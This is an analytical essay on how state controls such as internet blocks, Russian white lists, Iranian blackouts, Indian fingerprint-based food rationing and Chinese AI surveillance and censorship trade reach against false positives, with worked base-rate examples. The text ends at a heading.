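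How quickly access is cut off also matters. China slowed Google down for years before blocking it completely in 2014, and Hobbs and Roberts suggest that this may have weaned users off it without their ever suddenly needing a workaround. An abrupt block makes everyone affected need one at the same time. In Spain in 2025, blocks aimed at pirate websites also cut off legitimate ones that shared their internet addresses. Proton VPN (2025) reported that its Spanish sign-ups rose by 110% in February and 200% in October. The company has a commercial interest in showing demand for VPNs and gives percentages without the number of people, but the increases are consistent with the gateway effect.

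Hobbs and Roberts add that the effect depends on a low risk of punishment, and ordinary Chinese users ran little risk in 2014. The newest evidence needs careful reading, for one reason because it comes from Xinjiang, where the government has severely punished people merely for having WhatsApp on their phones. Batke and Edelson (2026), in *Behind the Great Firewall*, analysed leaked reports from a Chinese company that monitored two large networks there between January and July 2023. Only about 4% of the traffic crossing the region's borders went to or came from other countries. About 48,000 users a day connected to Google, but they exchanged an average of 1.7 megabytes each, less than one search uses, so most of these attempts probably failed.

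Earlier estimates of VPN use in China ranged from 3 to 30% of internet users. Batke and Edelson conclude that the share is probably a few percent, and that it would still be in single digits if use elsewhere were two or three times as high as in Xinjiang. The traffic totals alone can't establish this. If 30% of users each sent a tenth of their data through a VPN, that would be only 3% of all traffic, less than the 4% that crossed the national border. The leak is better evidence that people in Xinjiang read and watched very little from abroad than it is of how many used a VPN, and a censor may care more about the former.

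Low use also doesn't mean that people have stopped wanting foreign services. For a few weeks in May and June 2023, WhatsApp use on one of the two networks rose by several orders of magnitude, perhaps because a new tool worked briefly or a technical change let the traffic through. An assessor who measured only in April would have missed this increase.

A government that can no longer control internet use by making access inconvenient can still cut the connection altogether, as Iran did during the protests of January 2026. According to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026), the shutdown stopped every circumvention tool that relied on an ordinary internet connection, but it also stopped almost everything else online.

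## Counting what it costs to close the gaps

Controls far less drastic than Iran's shutdown also stop harmless activity. Tightening a control usually produces more **false positives**, which are harmless people or acts that a system treats as a threat. The formula for reach does not count them.

Suppose a shop that sells subsidised food gets 1,000 claims a month, 950 of them genuine and 50 fraudulent. The shop replaces a glance at the customer's card with a fingerprint scan:

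| Check | Fraudulent claims refused, out of 50 | Genuine claims refused, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Card | 10 | 5 |
| Fingerprint | 40 | 43 |

Compared with the card, the scanner raises reach from 20% to 80% and stops 30 more frauds, but it also turns away 38 more people who are entitled to food. It refuses only 4.5% of genuine customers, but that adds up to many people because genuine customers far outnumber fraudulent ones.

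Refusals also differ in how much harm they do. A customer who fails the scan on Monday and gets the grain on Tuesday loses a morning, while one who fails for three months may go hungry. Some people give up and stop coming, so the shop's records don't show them as refused. An assessor therefore has to survey everyone entitled to the food, including those who have stopped coming.

### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

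In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) counted both the fraud and the harm to genuine claimants in India's largest welfare programme, which sells grain to poor households at a token price through local shops. The state delivers the grain to the shops' dealers, some of whom sell part of it on the open market instead. Economists call the grain that never reaches the households *leakage*.

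In 2016 the eastern state of Jharkhand began requiring customers to give a fingerprint, which a machine in the shop matched against the Aadhaar identity database. The researchers randomised which of 132 sub-districts got the requirement first, in an area with about 15 million beneficiaries. This let them compare households that had to give a fingerprint with similar households that did not yet have to.

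In the first phase, the fingerprint requirement did not reduce leakage by itself, and it harmed some genuine beneficiaries. Collecting food became slightly more trouble for the average household, and households that had not previously linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10% less than similar households elsewhere.

The fingerprint scan failed to stop leakage because it didn't measure how much grain the dealer handed over. It was only good evidence that a customer came to the shop. If a family is entitled to 20 kilograms, the dealer can scan a family member's finger, record 20 and hand over 17.

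In 2017 the state began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to deliver. Until then it had sent each shop its full quota every month. Now it worked out how much grain a shop should have left over and sent that much less.

Suppose a shop's quota is 2,000 kilograms a month and its machine records sales of 1,600. Officials assume that the other 400 are in the storeroom and deliver only 1,600 the next month. The dealer can serve everybody if the 400 are still there, but customers go short if the dealer has already sold them on the open market. If the machine has been running for ten months, the missing stock comes to 4,000 kilograms, and the state could deliver nothing for two months while its records showed a full storeroom.

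Leakage fell substantially after this change, but so did the amount of food households received. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. That figure includes both people who missed one delivery and those who went without for longer. The evidence for this phase is weaker than for the first because the state did not randomise who got the new delivery rule, so the researchers had to compare outcomes before and after the change and try to rule out other causes.

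The harm would not have shown up in the state's budget. Suppose the state spends 100 rupees less on grain, of which 75 would have gone to corrupt dealers and 25 to entitled households. In the accounts, all 100 look like savings from fighting corruption. If a rupee matters *w* times as much to a poor family as to the treasury, the state gains 100 and the families lose the equivalent of 25*w*, so the cut does more good than harm only if *w* is below 4. Someone who thinks a rupee of food for a hungry household is worth five rupees to the treasury should oppose the cut, even though three-quarters of the savings come from corrupt dealers.

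Much of this harm was avoidable. The state could have started every shop with a clean record, or checked a sample of storerooms before assuming they held grain. It could also have let dealers serve customers whose fingerprints would not scan. Such an exception is awkward in a ration shop because the dealer granting it is the person the state is trying to control. Exceptions are easier to arrange in a hospital, where the people who need them are mostly trusted staff.

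### Emergency access to hospital records

A hospital cannot predict which doctor will need which patient's record. Many record systems therefore have an approved exception called **break-glass access**, after the glass over a fire alarm. It lets a doctor open a record without prior permission, usually after giving a reason, and the system logs the access for later review. If a patient arrives unconscious at night, the doctor does not have to wait for an administrator to grant access, and an employee who is curious about a neighbour's record knows that opening it will leave a trace.

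Allowing exceptions to access rules works only if they are rare enough to review. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system. In one month, more than 40% of users invoked the exception, and they used it on more than half of the patients. Few of these uses can have been emergencies in the ordinary sense. The permissions did not match how staff worked, for example when a patient moved to another ward or a specialist gave a second opinion.

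Suppose a hospital logs 10,000 emergency accesses a month and 50 of them are snooping. If each access takes five minutes to review, checking them all would take 833 hours a month, the work of about five full-time employees. A reviewer who checks a random 200 would find one case of snooping on average, and would have a 37% chance of finding none. Staff would soon learn that they can give any reason they like. An auditor might accurately report that the hospital logs every exception, even though the hospital would act on almost none of the snooping.

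Making the exception harder to use would mostly delay legitimate care and bring back borrowed passwords. It would be better to find out which exceptions are routine and turn them into ordinary permissions. If 9,000 of the 10,000 follow a few predictable patterns, such as a transfer between wards, the system can grant access automatically in those cases. If all the snooping is in the remaining 1,000, a random check of 200 of those would now find about ten cases. But some snoopers may qualify for the new permissions, so the hospital would still have to check a sample of ordinary accesses.

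Qin, Freebairn and Smith (2013), in *Capability Exchange*, built a prototype that works in a similar way for medicines. Their example is a barcode system that did not recognise two 5 mg tablets as equivalent to one of 10 mg. A nurse with an order for 10 mg and only 5 mg tablets in stock had to withhold the medicine or go outside the system. In the prototype:

1. The doctor's order gives the nurse permission to administer one 10 mg tablet.
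2. The nurse drafts an alternative, two 5 mg tablets, and asks to exchange the original permission for it.
3. If the doctor agrees, the system cancels the first permission and issues the new one.
4. The doctor can also approve similar exchanges in advance, so the next nurse doesn't have to ask.

The record then shows what the patient actually received, which it may not do after a workaround. Qin and colleagues describe clinicians who entered a one-litre drip bag as 0.85 litres so that the empty-bag alarm would sound earlier. The patient never had to wait for a new bag, but the record could show 15% less fluid than the patient received.

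The prototype was demonstrated but not tried on a ward, so it is not evidence that nurses would have time for step 2. Step 4 is also risky if doctors approve exchanges too broadly. But the design reduces workarounds by making the official way as quick as the unofficial one, without tightening controls.

### Russia's shutdowns and white lists

Russia has spent nearly a decade closing gaps in its internet controls, with growing harm to ordinary users. Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026) traces this effort to a 2017 law that required VPN providers to block the sites Russia had banned. The law exempted the authorities and companies that needed unrestricted access for technical reasons. In 2018 the internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, tried to block the messaging app Telegram by blocking millions of internet addresses belonging to Amazon and Google.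 This disrupted unrelated businesses, but Telegram kept working. A 2019 law made every telecoms operator install equipment that lets Roskomnadzor filter traffic directly.

In 2025 the state turned to a much blunter measure when the security service, the FSB, began ordering operators to shut down mobile internet in whole regions for days at a time. Its stated reason was that Ukrainian attack drones can use mobile internet to navigate. The shutdowns may well stop some drones, but nobody outside the government can compare the number of drones stopped with the number of people cut off.

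That autumn the government introduced **white lists** of websites that must remain accessible during mobile shutdowns. An ordinary blocklist lets through every site that isn't on it, so its typical error is to miss a forbidden site. With a white list, the typical error is blocking a harmless site that officials haven't yet approved, because every site is blocked by default. Far more sites are harmless than forbidden, so the switch greatly increases the number of errors that affect innocent users.

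A white list also leaves people dependent on a few services. In *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026), a frequent traveller called Alex said that when an attack hit the data centres of Yandex, a large Russian technology company, people could not order groceries, call a taxi or use navigation because the alternatives weren't on the list. Another resident, Albert, said that mobile internet is almost always blocked in the neighbourhood where his mother works, and that he changes the name of his Wi-Fi network to send her messages. He said restrictions now usually start straight after a drone alert, but do not always end with it.

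Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) reports that unapproved material was still getting past Russia's list of approved sites, partly because companies check a site when it joins the list but the site can change afterwards. The ministry asked hosting companies to keep approved sites on separate blocks of internet addresses. Each such fix makes the list harder to abuse but also gives legitimate companies more work to stay on it.

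### Nine million downloads

*Two phones and an app* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives figures on how Russians responded. People downloaded Russia's five leading VPN apps from Google's app store 9.2 million times in March 2026, 14 times as often as a year earlier, according to data from Digital Budget, a Moscow consultancy.

One person may account for several of these 9.2 million downloads. Roskomnadzor has restricted access to hundreds of VPNs, so people have to keep finding new ones, and Alex sometimes has to try three or four before one connects. If each person downloaded four of the top five that month, the total would represent 2.3 million people, some of whom may never have got a connection. But the total leaves out iPhones, less popular services and everyone who had already installed a working VPN, so the number of users could also be well above 9.2 million.

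The growth rate is also hard to interpret. When Roskomnadzor blocks a VPN with a million users and they all download another, downloads rise by a million but the number of users stays the same. If a typical user needed one new VPN a year in early 2025 and one a month in early 2026, downloads would rise 12-fold without a single new user. The number of users almost certainly rose too, since the state was blocking more of what people wanted, but part of the 14-fold rise in downloads may reflect more blocking of VPNs rather than more evasion.

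Counts of shutdowns need similar care. Pedler reports 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026, or about two a day. The count comes from Amnezia, a VPN provider that benefits when people worry about losing access. An incident can last a few hours or several days and affect one operator or a whole region, so the total doesn't measure how many people lost access or for how long. A neighbourhood where the internet is always down might add very little to the total. Amnezia also collected data in April and May but then had to pause the project after what it described as an attack by Roskomnadzor, so its figures can't show whether shutdowns became more common over the summer. The count is best treated as evidence that disruptions were frequent and widespread.

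A better measure would be the total number of hours that people were cut off. If a shutdown leaves 200,000 people without mobile internet for ten hours, the total is two million user-hours. An assessor could then ask what share of those people had a wired connection, which often stays up, and what they would have used their phones for. An hour in which nobody can call an ambulance through an app or pay at a pharmacy could do more damage than two million hours of lost entertainment.

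### Who pays, and who can complain

The disruption became a political problem when it affected influential people. In March 2026 Moscow had an outage of nearly three weeks. According to the Reuters report, it upset senior officials who needed the internet and Telegram to organise votes for the ruling party before September's parliamentary election. The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026) describes Muscovites turning to cash and paper maps. It also describes criticism from groups that rarely attack the state, including pro-war reporters and regional governors.

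In April Vladimir Putin told lawmakers that concentrating only on bans was "counterproductive", and instructed the government to act more gently. His approval rating had fallen from 75.1% in February to 65.6%, according to a state pollster. Rising prices, higher taxes and weariness with the war probably contributed too, so the fall doesn't show how much support the shutdowns lost him, but the government was evidently worried enough to respond.

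Albert complained to Pedler that shutdowns have become routine in regional cities, while similar ones in the capital attract far more attention. Alex found the worst disruption in places with fewer than half a million people. A state can therefore keep a very harmful control in place if most of the harm falls on people officials can safely ignore. The same was true in Jharkhand, where the families who lost their grain had much less influence than the dealers or the treasury.

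Russian officials also avoid some of the disruption. Reuters' sources said that even loyal officials download VPNs and carry several phones. Putin's envoy Kirill Dmitriev posts regularly on X, which nobody can open in Russia without a VPN. Using one is legal, but officials who do so have less reason to notice how much the blocks hinder everyone else. Their example also makes it harder to persuade people that anyone who wants a VPN must be doing something wrong.

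In the same month, on Roskomnadzor's instructions, government offices, banks and large online shops began turning away visitors who had a VPN switched on. This made private companies enforce the state's policy against their own customers. It coincided with a 10% drop in traffic at Wildberries, Russia's equivalent of Amazon. A drop in traffic doesn't necessarily mean an equal drop in sales, and other things may have changed that month, but some shoppers probably decided not to bother turning off their VPN.

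An interior designer in the Reuters report turns on a VPN to talk to friends abroad on WhatsApp, turns it off to buy a train ticket, and picks up a second phone to read clients' messages on MAX, a messaging app that the state promotes. She keeps MAX on a separate phone because critics warn that the authorities could use it to track people, which its owner, VK, denies. One source said that some officials remove the microphone and camera from phones with MAX installed. Both the designer and these officials would appear in the app's statistics as users, although they try to give it as little information as possible.

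The state is also making MAX cheaper to use. The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026) reports that the major mobile operators agreed in July to stop charging for the data MAX uses. Eckel's *Russia Wants To Build a State-Run VPN. What Could Go Wrong?* describes a June proposal for a government-run VPN, which would be a sanctioned exception to the state's own blocks. It could help companies that need foreign websites, but few people would want to use it to read banned news, since the government could see who was connecting.

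### After the election

The restraint Putin called for did not last long. In the week after the September election, ten VPN services said they faced tighter blocking, according to Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026). The services are anonymous and have an interest in the story, but their account is supported by the government's budget, which includes a record 60 billion rubles for traffic filtering over three years. That is about 140 rubles a year for each of Russia's roughly 145 million people, which is small compared with a lost day's trade. Most of the cost falls outside the budget, on the people and companies whose traffic the filters disrupt.

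In October the digital development ministry was considering a limit on how much foreign data each person can use, on home internet as well as mobile networks. Meduza's *Russia still hasn’t found an effective way to curb VPNs* explains that most VPN servers are abroad, so all of a user's traffic counts as foreign while the VPN is on, even visits to Russian websites. An earlier version of the plan, for mobile networks only, would have charged people extra for foreign data above 15 gigabytes a month, at 150 rubles per gigabyte according to BBC News Russian.

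Under that earlier plan, someone with no VPN who used 25 gigabytes from foreign sites would have paid 1,500 rubles extra, while someone who used a VPN only to read banned news might have used one gigabyte and paid nothing. The limit would mainly have affected people who watch a lot of video. Some of them might not have known they were using foreign data, because a Russian web page can load its pictures or fonts from abroad, and traffic between two Russian networks can pass through another country. Still, if the aim is to make people switch their VPNs off for most of the day, the limit could succeed. As in China, a small inconvenience might be enough to deter people who don't care much about foreign news.

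The ministry has said it is too early to know which measures will reach the final bill. The size of the limit, the penalty for exceeding it and any exemptions are still undecided, and the number of false positives depends on all three. A generous limit with exemptions for ordinary foreign services would catch few innocent users but would also miss most VPN users.

### Iran's blackouts

Iran has gone much further than Russia. In June 2025, during a twelve-day war with Israel, it cut most international internet access for several days. It did so again during mass protests on 8 January 2026, and that blackout lasted for most of the rest of the month. A third began with another war on 28 February and lasted until 26 May. Amjadi (2026), in *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran*, gives its length as 88 days.

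Iran's shutdowns changed in method as well as length. Gazzetta's *The seams between autocratic systems* describes a "stealth blackout" in which Iran's networks still looked connected from abroad, but people inside the country could not use foreign services. An assessor who tested only whether Iran's networks responded would have missed most of that shutdown. The long blackout of 2026 was much easier to detect. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that internet traffic stayed below 1% of its earlier level, then reached 40% of the year's high on 26 May.

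If traffic is a rough guide to what people could do, the blackout had a reach of about 99%, but it stopped legitimate activity almost as thoroughly. If one in every hundred things Iranians did online was something the government wanted to prevent, the blackout blocked about 99 harmless acts for each forbidden one.

The economic cost of Iran's 88-day internet blackout is harder to establish than its length. Multiplying a normal day's online trade by 88 would overstate the loss, because some customers bought in person or waited until the connection came back. This estimate could also understate the loss, because a business that closed in April doesn't reopen when the internet does. *The Internet Blackout Did More Than Disconnect Iran* (Miller, 2026) describes serious damage to jobs, investment and the digital economy. The article appeared in an outlet that strongly opposes the Iranian government,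 so it is weak evidence of the size of the damage, but it is hard to see how a modern economy could lose its foreign connections for three months without such damage.

Some people lost more access than others. Iran's domestic network, the National Information Network, can keep banking, government services and online shopping running without most foreign connections. Some officials and journalists have also had SIM cards that give them unfiltered internet. The cards caused public anger in November 2025, when X began to display the country each account was connecting from. Digital Impact Lab's *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (2026), a review of posts on X, found Iranians asking why some institutions stay online when everyone else is cut off.

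Bitcoin transactions are a small clue to how uneven the blackout was. EconoTimes reports that a measure of Iranian Bitcoin activity rose from about 20% of its normal level near the start of the blackout to above 75% by the end, although total traffic was under 1% for nearly all of that time. Some people clearly found or kept a connection, but the data do not show whether they were ordinary households or a few large holders with privileged access.

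Iran's government was willing to accept losses that Russia's has so far imposed only in particular places. It was also prepared to use force against protesters, so it did not have to rely on blackouts alone to prevent unrest. Yet it restored access, slowly and with tighter filtering than before. Habibinia (2026), in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*, reported in June that connections were slower and that Instagram and TikTok were very hard to reach even with a VPN. The government had apparently decided that it needed at least a poor connection to the rest of the world.

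### Whether cost limits control or only delays it

One of two ways to read these cases is that disruption from shutdowns limits a government's control. A government that cuts off its citizens also cuts off shops, banks, factories and its own officials, who then press it to stop. Moscow's outage ended, Putin asked for restraint, and Iran reconnected after 88 days. After nearly a decade of effort, Russia still has not stopped people from using VPNs.

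On the second reading, the economic cost of blocking only delays it. Gazzetta argues that supporters of a free internet relied for years on the belief that no government would block a major platform, because doing so would harm too many businesses. Iran then built a domestic network that made blocking cheaper, and Russia is moving in the same direction with its white lists and MAX. If that argument is right, Putin's restraint in April was a pause before an election, and each new domestic service makes the next shutdown less disruptive.

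Iran's blackouts grew from days to weeks to months as the domestic network developed, which seems to support the second reading. But the length of a blackout depends on what the government thinks it gains as well as what it loses. A government that fears for its survival will accept more damage than one facing a minor protest, even if its domestic network hasn't improved. Iran fought two wars and faced mass protests in this period, so the longer blackouts may reflect greater fear, smaller losses from blocking, or both. To tell which, an assessor would need to know how much a day without foreign internet costs the country and whether that cost is falling.

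Domestic substitutes also can't replace everything. A Russian can message a Russian client on MAX and pay through a Russian bank, but an exporter still has to reach customers abroad, and a programmer still needs foreign software. The second reading fits everyday services much better than it fits trade or research. A government could give access only to exporters and programmers. That would again reduce the harm to trade and research, but officials would have to decide who qualifies, and some of them would sell or trade the privilege.

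People can find substitutes too. On 30 September 2026 an Iranian deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if the satellite internet service Starlink spread widely, the state could no longer cut off the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. Digital Impact Lab notes that the earlier shutdown depended on infrastructure the state physically controls, which does not include satellite terminals. Hakami may have exaggerated to justify a crackdown on Starlink. But if he is right, a complete blackout would become more damaging after years in which the domestic network had made it less so, because a power cut would also stop the banks and government services that the network was built to protect.

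On balance, the evidence suggests that cost limits control, but that governments can move the limit by building substitutes and making the cost fall on people with little influence. Russia is further from achieving this than Iran. When people in Moscow and St Petersburg lost connections on 23 November 2026, some said that even white-listed sites were unavailable, according to Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026). The cause was unknown, so this may have been an ordinary fault. But as long as approved services fail along with everything else, a long shutdown in the capital will remain expensive. If people in Moscow could still get taxis, groceries and payments through another three-week outage, officials would have much less reason to end it.

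## Judging what AI lets a state see

A blackout cuts off everyone because the government doesn't know who is about to protest. A government that did know could leave the internet on and deal with a few hundred people instead. The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that AI would let authoritarian governments work out what their subjects want and manipulate them, so that concentrating information would become an advantage instead of a handicap. Farrell (2023) disagrees in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, arguing that officials in such states distort the data their careers depend on, and that a machine trained on this data gives bad answers. Both may be partly right, because police software could be good at recognising faces but bad at guessing what people think.

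### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) provide the strongest evidence that AI extends a state's control in *AI-tocracy*. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They also searched nearly 3 million government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition companies, and found 28,023 by police and other security agencies. One city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

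Security agencies tend to buy AI after trouble. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases there rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A simple comparison would therefore find the most AI in the most restless places, and could make it look useless. The researchers got round this by using the weather, which the police cannot choose:

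1. They collected 18 daily measurements, such as rain, thunder and visibility, from the weather station nearest each prefecture.
2. A statistical procedure picked out the combinations that best predicted unrest. Weather mattered mainly on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China.
3. They used these combinations to estimate how much unrest each prefecture's weather favoured in each quarter.
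4. They checked whether the same weather led to less unrest where security agencies had already bought more AI.

The link between weather favouring unrest and actual unrest was weaker where police had more AI. With an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in such weather was associated with about 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. With one standard deviation more AI, the increase was about 0.69, a quarter smaller. The 95% confidence interval for that reduction runs from roughly zero to a half. With the full set of controls for local income, population and government revenue, the estimated reduction is 28%, and the statistical evidence for it is slightly stronger.

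Cameras made the software more effective. An increase of one standard deviation in a combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras cut the weather's effect on unrest by more than half, while cameras alone had no detectable effect. But the same estimates imply that in average weather, places with more of both had more unrest. The equipment was associated with less unrest only when the weather was at least 0.43 standard deviations more favorable to unrest than average. This is probably because agencies buy the equipment where they expect trouble, and the researchers could not fully correct for that.

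Unlike the weather, the AI purchases in this study were not random, so something else that came with police AI, such as a tougher local security chief, might have kept people at home. Beraja and colleagues tested several such explanations. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security agencies had no clear effect, so a general taste for technology is probably not the cause. Past unrest and local leaders' promotion prospects did not explain the result.

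News reports are also an imperfect count of unrest. The average prefecture had 2.4 events a quarter, with a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few very restless places probably strongly influence the result. Police who were good at preventing protests might also have kept more of them out of the news. The researchers reply that China has generally not censored news of local unrest, and that they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity.

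They also say they do not believe China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their evidence on how AI reduces unrest is anecdotal, so the technology could work by identifying protesters or just by frightening people who know about the cameras.

The purchases had effects beyond public order. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. Companies that won a security contract after a period of unrest produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Spending prompted by unrest therefore helped to fund better AI, some of which other governments could buy.

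### What censorship does to a censor's data

People can keep their opinions to themselves more easily than they can keep their faces off an identity card. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that withheld opinions leave AI censors with too little to learn from, which Yang calls the "authoritarian data problem".

Suppose 50 in every 1,000 posts about a city's government call for its leaders to resign. A model trained on 100,000 of these posts will have 5,000 such calls in its training data, in varied wording. If fear reduces them to one in 1,000, the data will contain only 100, many of them in coded language. If a factory then explodes and thousands of people stop being careful on the same evening, they will write things that hardly ever appeared in the training data.

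Farrell describes how Yang tested the idea on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. Yang scored the posts' political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company. The model became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, and the drop was larger in crises. According to an earlier abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), people reveal their true preferences during crises.

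More data from the same source barely improved accuracy, since it came from the same cautious people. Chinese-language Twitter posts on similar subjects improved it significantly because their writers had less reason to censor themselves, so Chinese censors benefit from free speech abroad.

*China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law 2026) is more doubtful about this remedy. Nathan Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist, and his essay for the Carnegie Endowment contains no original measurements. He points out that the slang and coded language on Weibo can be quite unlike anything on Twitter, and cites simulations in which foreign data did not make up for the bias in domestic data. The two accounts are compatible if Twitter posts restore only part of the lost accuracy. Yang's abstracts and Farrell's account report that accuracy falls, but not by how much. A fall from 95% to 93% would matter much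 less to a censor than one to 70%.

A case in Law's essay suggests that the weakness may not last long. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Chinese posts about "150 years old" surged, and then censors suppressed them. One user joked about immortality in a private WeChat message to a colleague, but the message vanished from the user's phone and never arrived. No model could have learned beforehand that this subject was sensitive, but someone could add it to a list within hours. If so, self-censorship makes the system slow to react to new subjects, and that delay still matters if people are gathering that night.

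Law also reports that people make the final decision in ambiguous cases. According to leaked documents about Chinese surveillance systems sold abroad, AI flags suspicious users or traffic, and human analysts review the alerts and adjust how sensitive the system is.

Language models may need fewer examples of local dissent than the kind of model Yang tested. TechCrunch obtained a dataset of 133,000 items for a language model to screen, with instructions to flag political satire, anything on Taiwan's politics, and historical analogies about current leaders. A model trained on a wide range of text can already recognize satire. Yang's *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* argues that better algorithms and more computing power are not enough to solve the problem, but training on uncensored foreign text also gives a model better data.

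A censored AI model could be bad at censorship. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Margaret Roberts told her interviewer, Truex, about using the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to analyse Chinese legal documents. It refused some questions and got others wrong. The authorities could avoid this by keeping an uncensored version for their own use, provided they trusted the people who ran it.

### The calibration dilemma

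Finding people who might cause trouble later is harder than censoring forbidden words that somebody has already written. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold. A low threshold lets the state catch more opponents but also more harmless people, who then have a grievance, while a high one spares harmless people but misses opponents. They call this the **calibration dilemma** and argue that better AI cannot remove it.

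In their example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it is right about 99% of the threats and 99% of everyone else, it flags 9.9 of the ten threats on average, along with about 10,000 of the other 999,990 people. Someone it flags has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of being a threat. The chance is this low because the **base rate**, meaning how common threats are in the whole population, is low.

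Accuracy can be a misleading measure when threats are rare. If ten people in a million are real threats, a system that never flags anybody is right about the other 999,990, which makes it 99.999% accurate but useless. An assessor should instead ask what share of real threats the system catches and what share of harmless people it flags.

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. But most of the problem in their example comes from the 1% of harmless people flagged, and a better system could have a lower figure. If it still catches 99% of real threats, the results are:

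| Share of harmless people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Real threats flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 1%, then 1% in an independent second check | 100 | 9.8 | 9% |

A flagged person has an even chance of being a threat once the share of harmless people flagged falls to about the base rate, here one in 100,000. That rate is very hard to reach, but the last row shows an easier way to get closer to even odds. A second check that is no better than the first removes 99% of the false positives if its errors are independent, and misses only 0.1 additional real threats on average. A third such check would leave one harmless person flagged.

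Two checks make independent errors only if the people wrongly flagged by the first are no more likely than other harmless people to be wrongly flagged by the second. Two models trained on the same police files will often make the same mistakes. A human reviewer may also repeat the machine's mistakes if they can see its score or would get into trouble for clearing the wrong person. Even checks that use different kinds of data can go wrong for the same reason. A dissident's neighbour may appear on camera with the dissident's friends, and the neighbour's phone will be near every meeting in the building. If a fifth of the 10,000 false positives have some trait that always causes both checks to flag them, the second check will still flag those 2,000, plus 1% of the other 8,000. That leaves 2,080 harmless people flagged, instead of the 100 expected if the errors were independent.

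Models also cannot tell people apart when the data on them are the same. Suppose 500 people have the same friends, movements and reading habits, and ten of them will eventually organise a protest. If nothing else in the data distinguishes the ten, the state has to flag all 500 or miss some of the ten. Some of the ten may not yet know what they will do. Repeated scanning adds more errors. A system that wrongly flags one in 10,000 people each day, at random, will flag nearly 36,000 people out of a million over a year.

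Anastasopoulos and Lian are therefore right that a trade-off remains, but wrong that better AI can't make it much less severe. A government that must either miss a few opponents or harass 100 people is far better off than one that must either miss them or harass 10,000.

The other two reasons are stronger than the arithmetic. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, so a model trained on last month's slang or meeting places goes out of date. Local officials also adjust the figures to please their superiors, reporting fewer threats when the centre wants stability and more when it wants vigilance. Neither problem depends on how much computing power the state has.

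They concede that AI can identify people the state already knows. Moscow's subway surveillance system identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin after a one-person demonstration in 2019. They say this differs in kind from predicting who is risky, but identification also produces errors when the people sought are rare. Suppose police look for ten known faces among a million passengers, and the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million. It would make ten million comparisons and produce about ten false matches. In practice, a match is easier to check than a prediction, because an officer can ask for identification and settle the question in a minute, while no document shows whether somebody is going to protest.

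### What false positives cost the state

The dilemma constrains a government only if false positives hurt it. Jennifer Pan, who studies political communication in China, told Truex that Chinese officials will tolerate many false positives to avoid missing one real threat. They may consider a list of 10,000 people a success because it excludes 99% of the population and still contains nearly all the real threats. The harm also depends heavily on what officials do to the people listed, since quietly watching 10,000 people creates far fewer grievances than detaining them.

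Anastasopoulos and Lian offer China's zero-Covid policy as evidence that false positives can cause a backlash. The health codes wrongly confined people who had little chance of appeal, and officials in Henan also misused the codes against bank depositors. Protests spread in November 2022, and on 7 December the government dropped many of its restrictions. They call this "threshold whiplash", a cycle of tightening followed by abrupt loosening. But the protesters were also angry about lockdowns, which would have confined them however accurate the codes were, so the episode is weak evidence about errors in predicting dissent. Pan attributes the backlash to lockdowns disrupting daily life for a large part of the population. Surveillance may provoke no such reaction if it harms only a few people and others credit it with reducing street crime. Roberts added that more accurate surveillance might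 cause less backlash and so become stronger.

Language models could greatly reduce the labor needed to check a long list. Reading the messages of 10,000 people, at half an hour per person, takes an analyst 5,000 hours, or about a month's work for 30 full-time employees. A language model could do it in far less time. Roberts pointed out that before AI, governments were limited by how many people they could recruit, train and supervise for this work. Pan was less sure that governments would gain overall, because the same models produce a large amount of new text to sort through.

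Evidence that would settle this is scarce. TechCrunch's dataset shows that somebody prepared a language model for censorship, and ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025) covers AI in Chinese policing, courts and prisons. Evidence that police use a system doesn't show how many more people it lets them find. The contracts that Beraja and colleagues analysed end in 2019, before police could buy anything like a current language model. Their estimate could therefore understate what AI can do now, and it doesn't cover reading private messages.

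### Whether ignorance makes a dictator less secure

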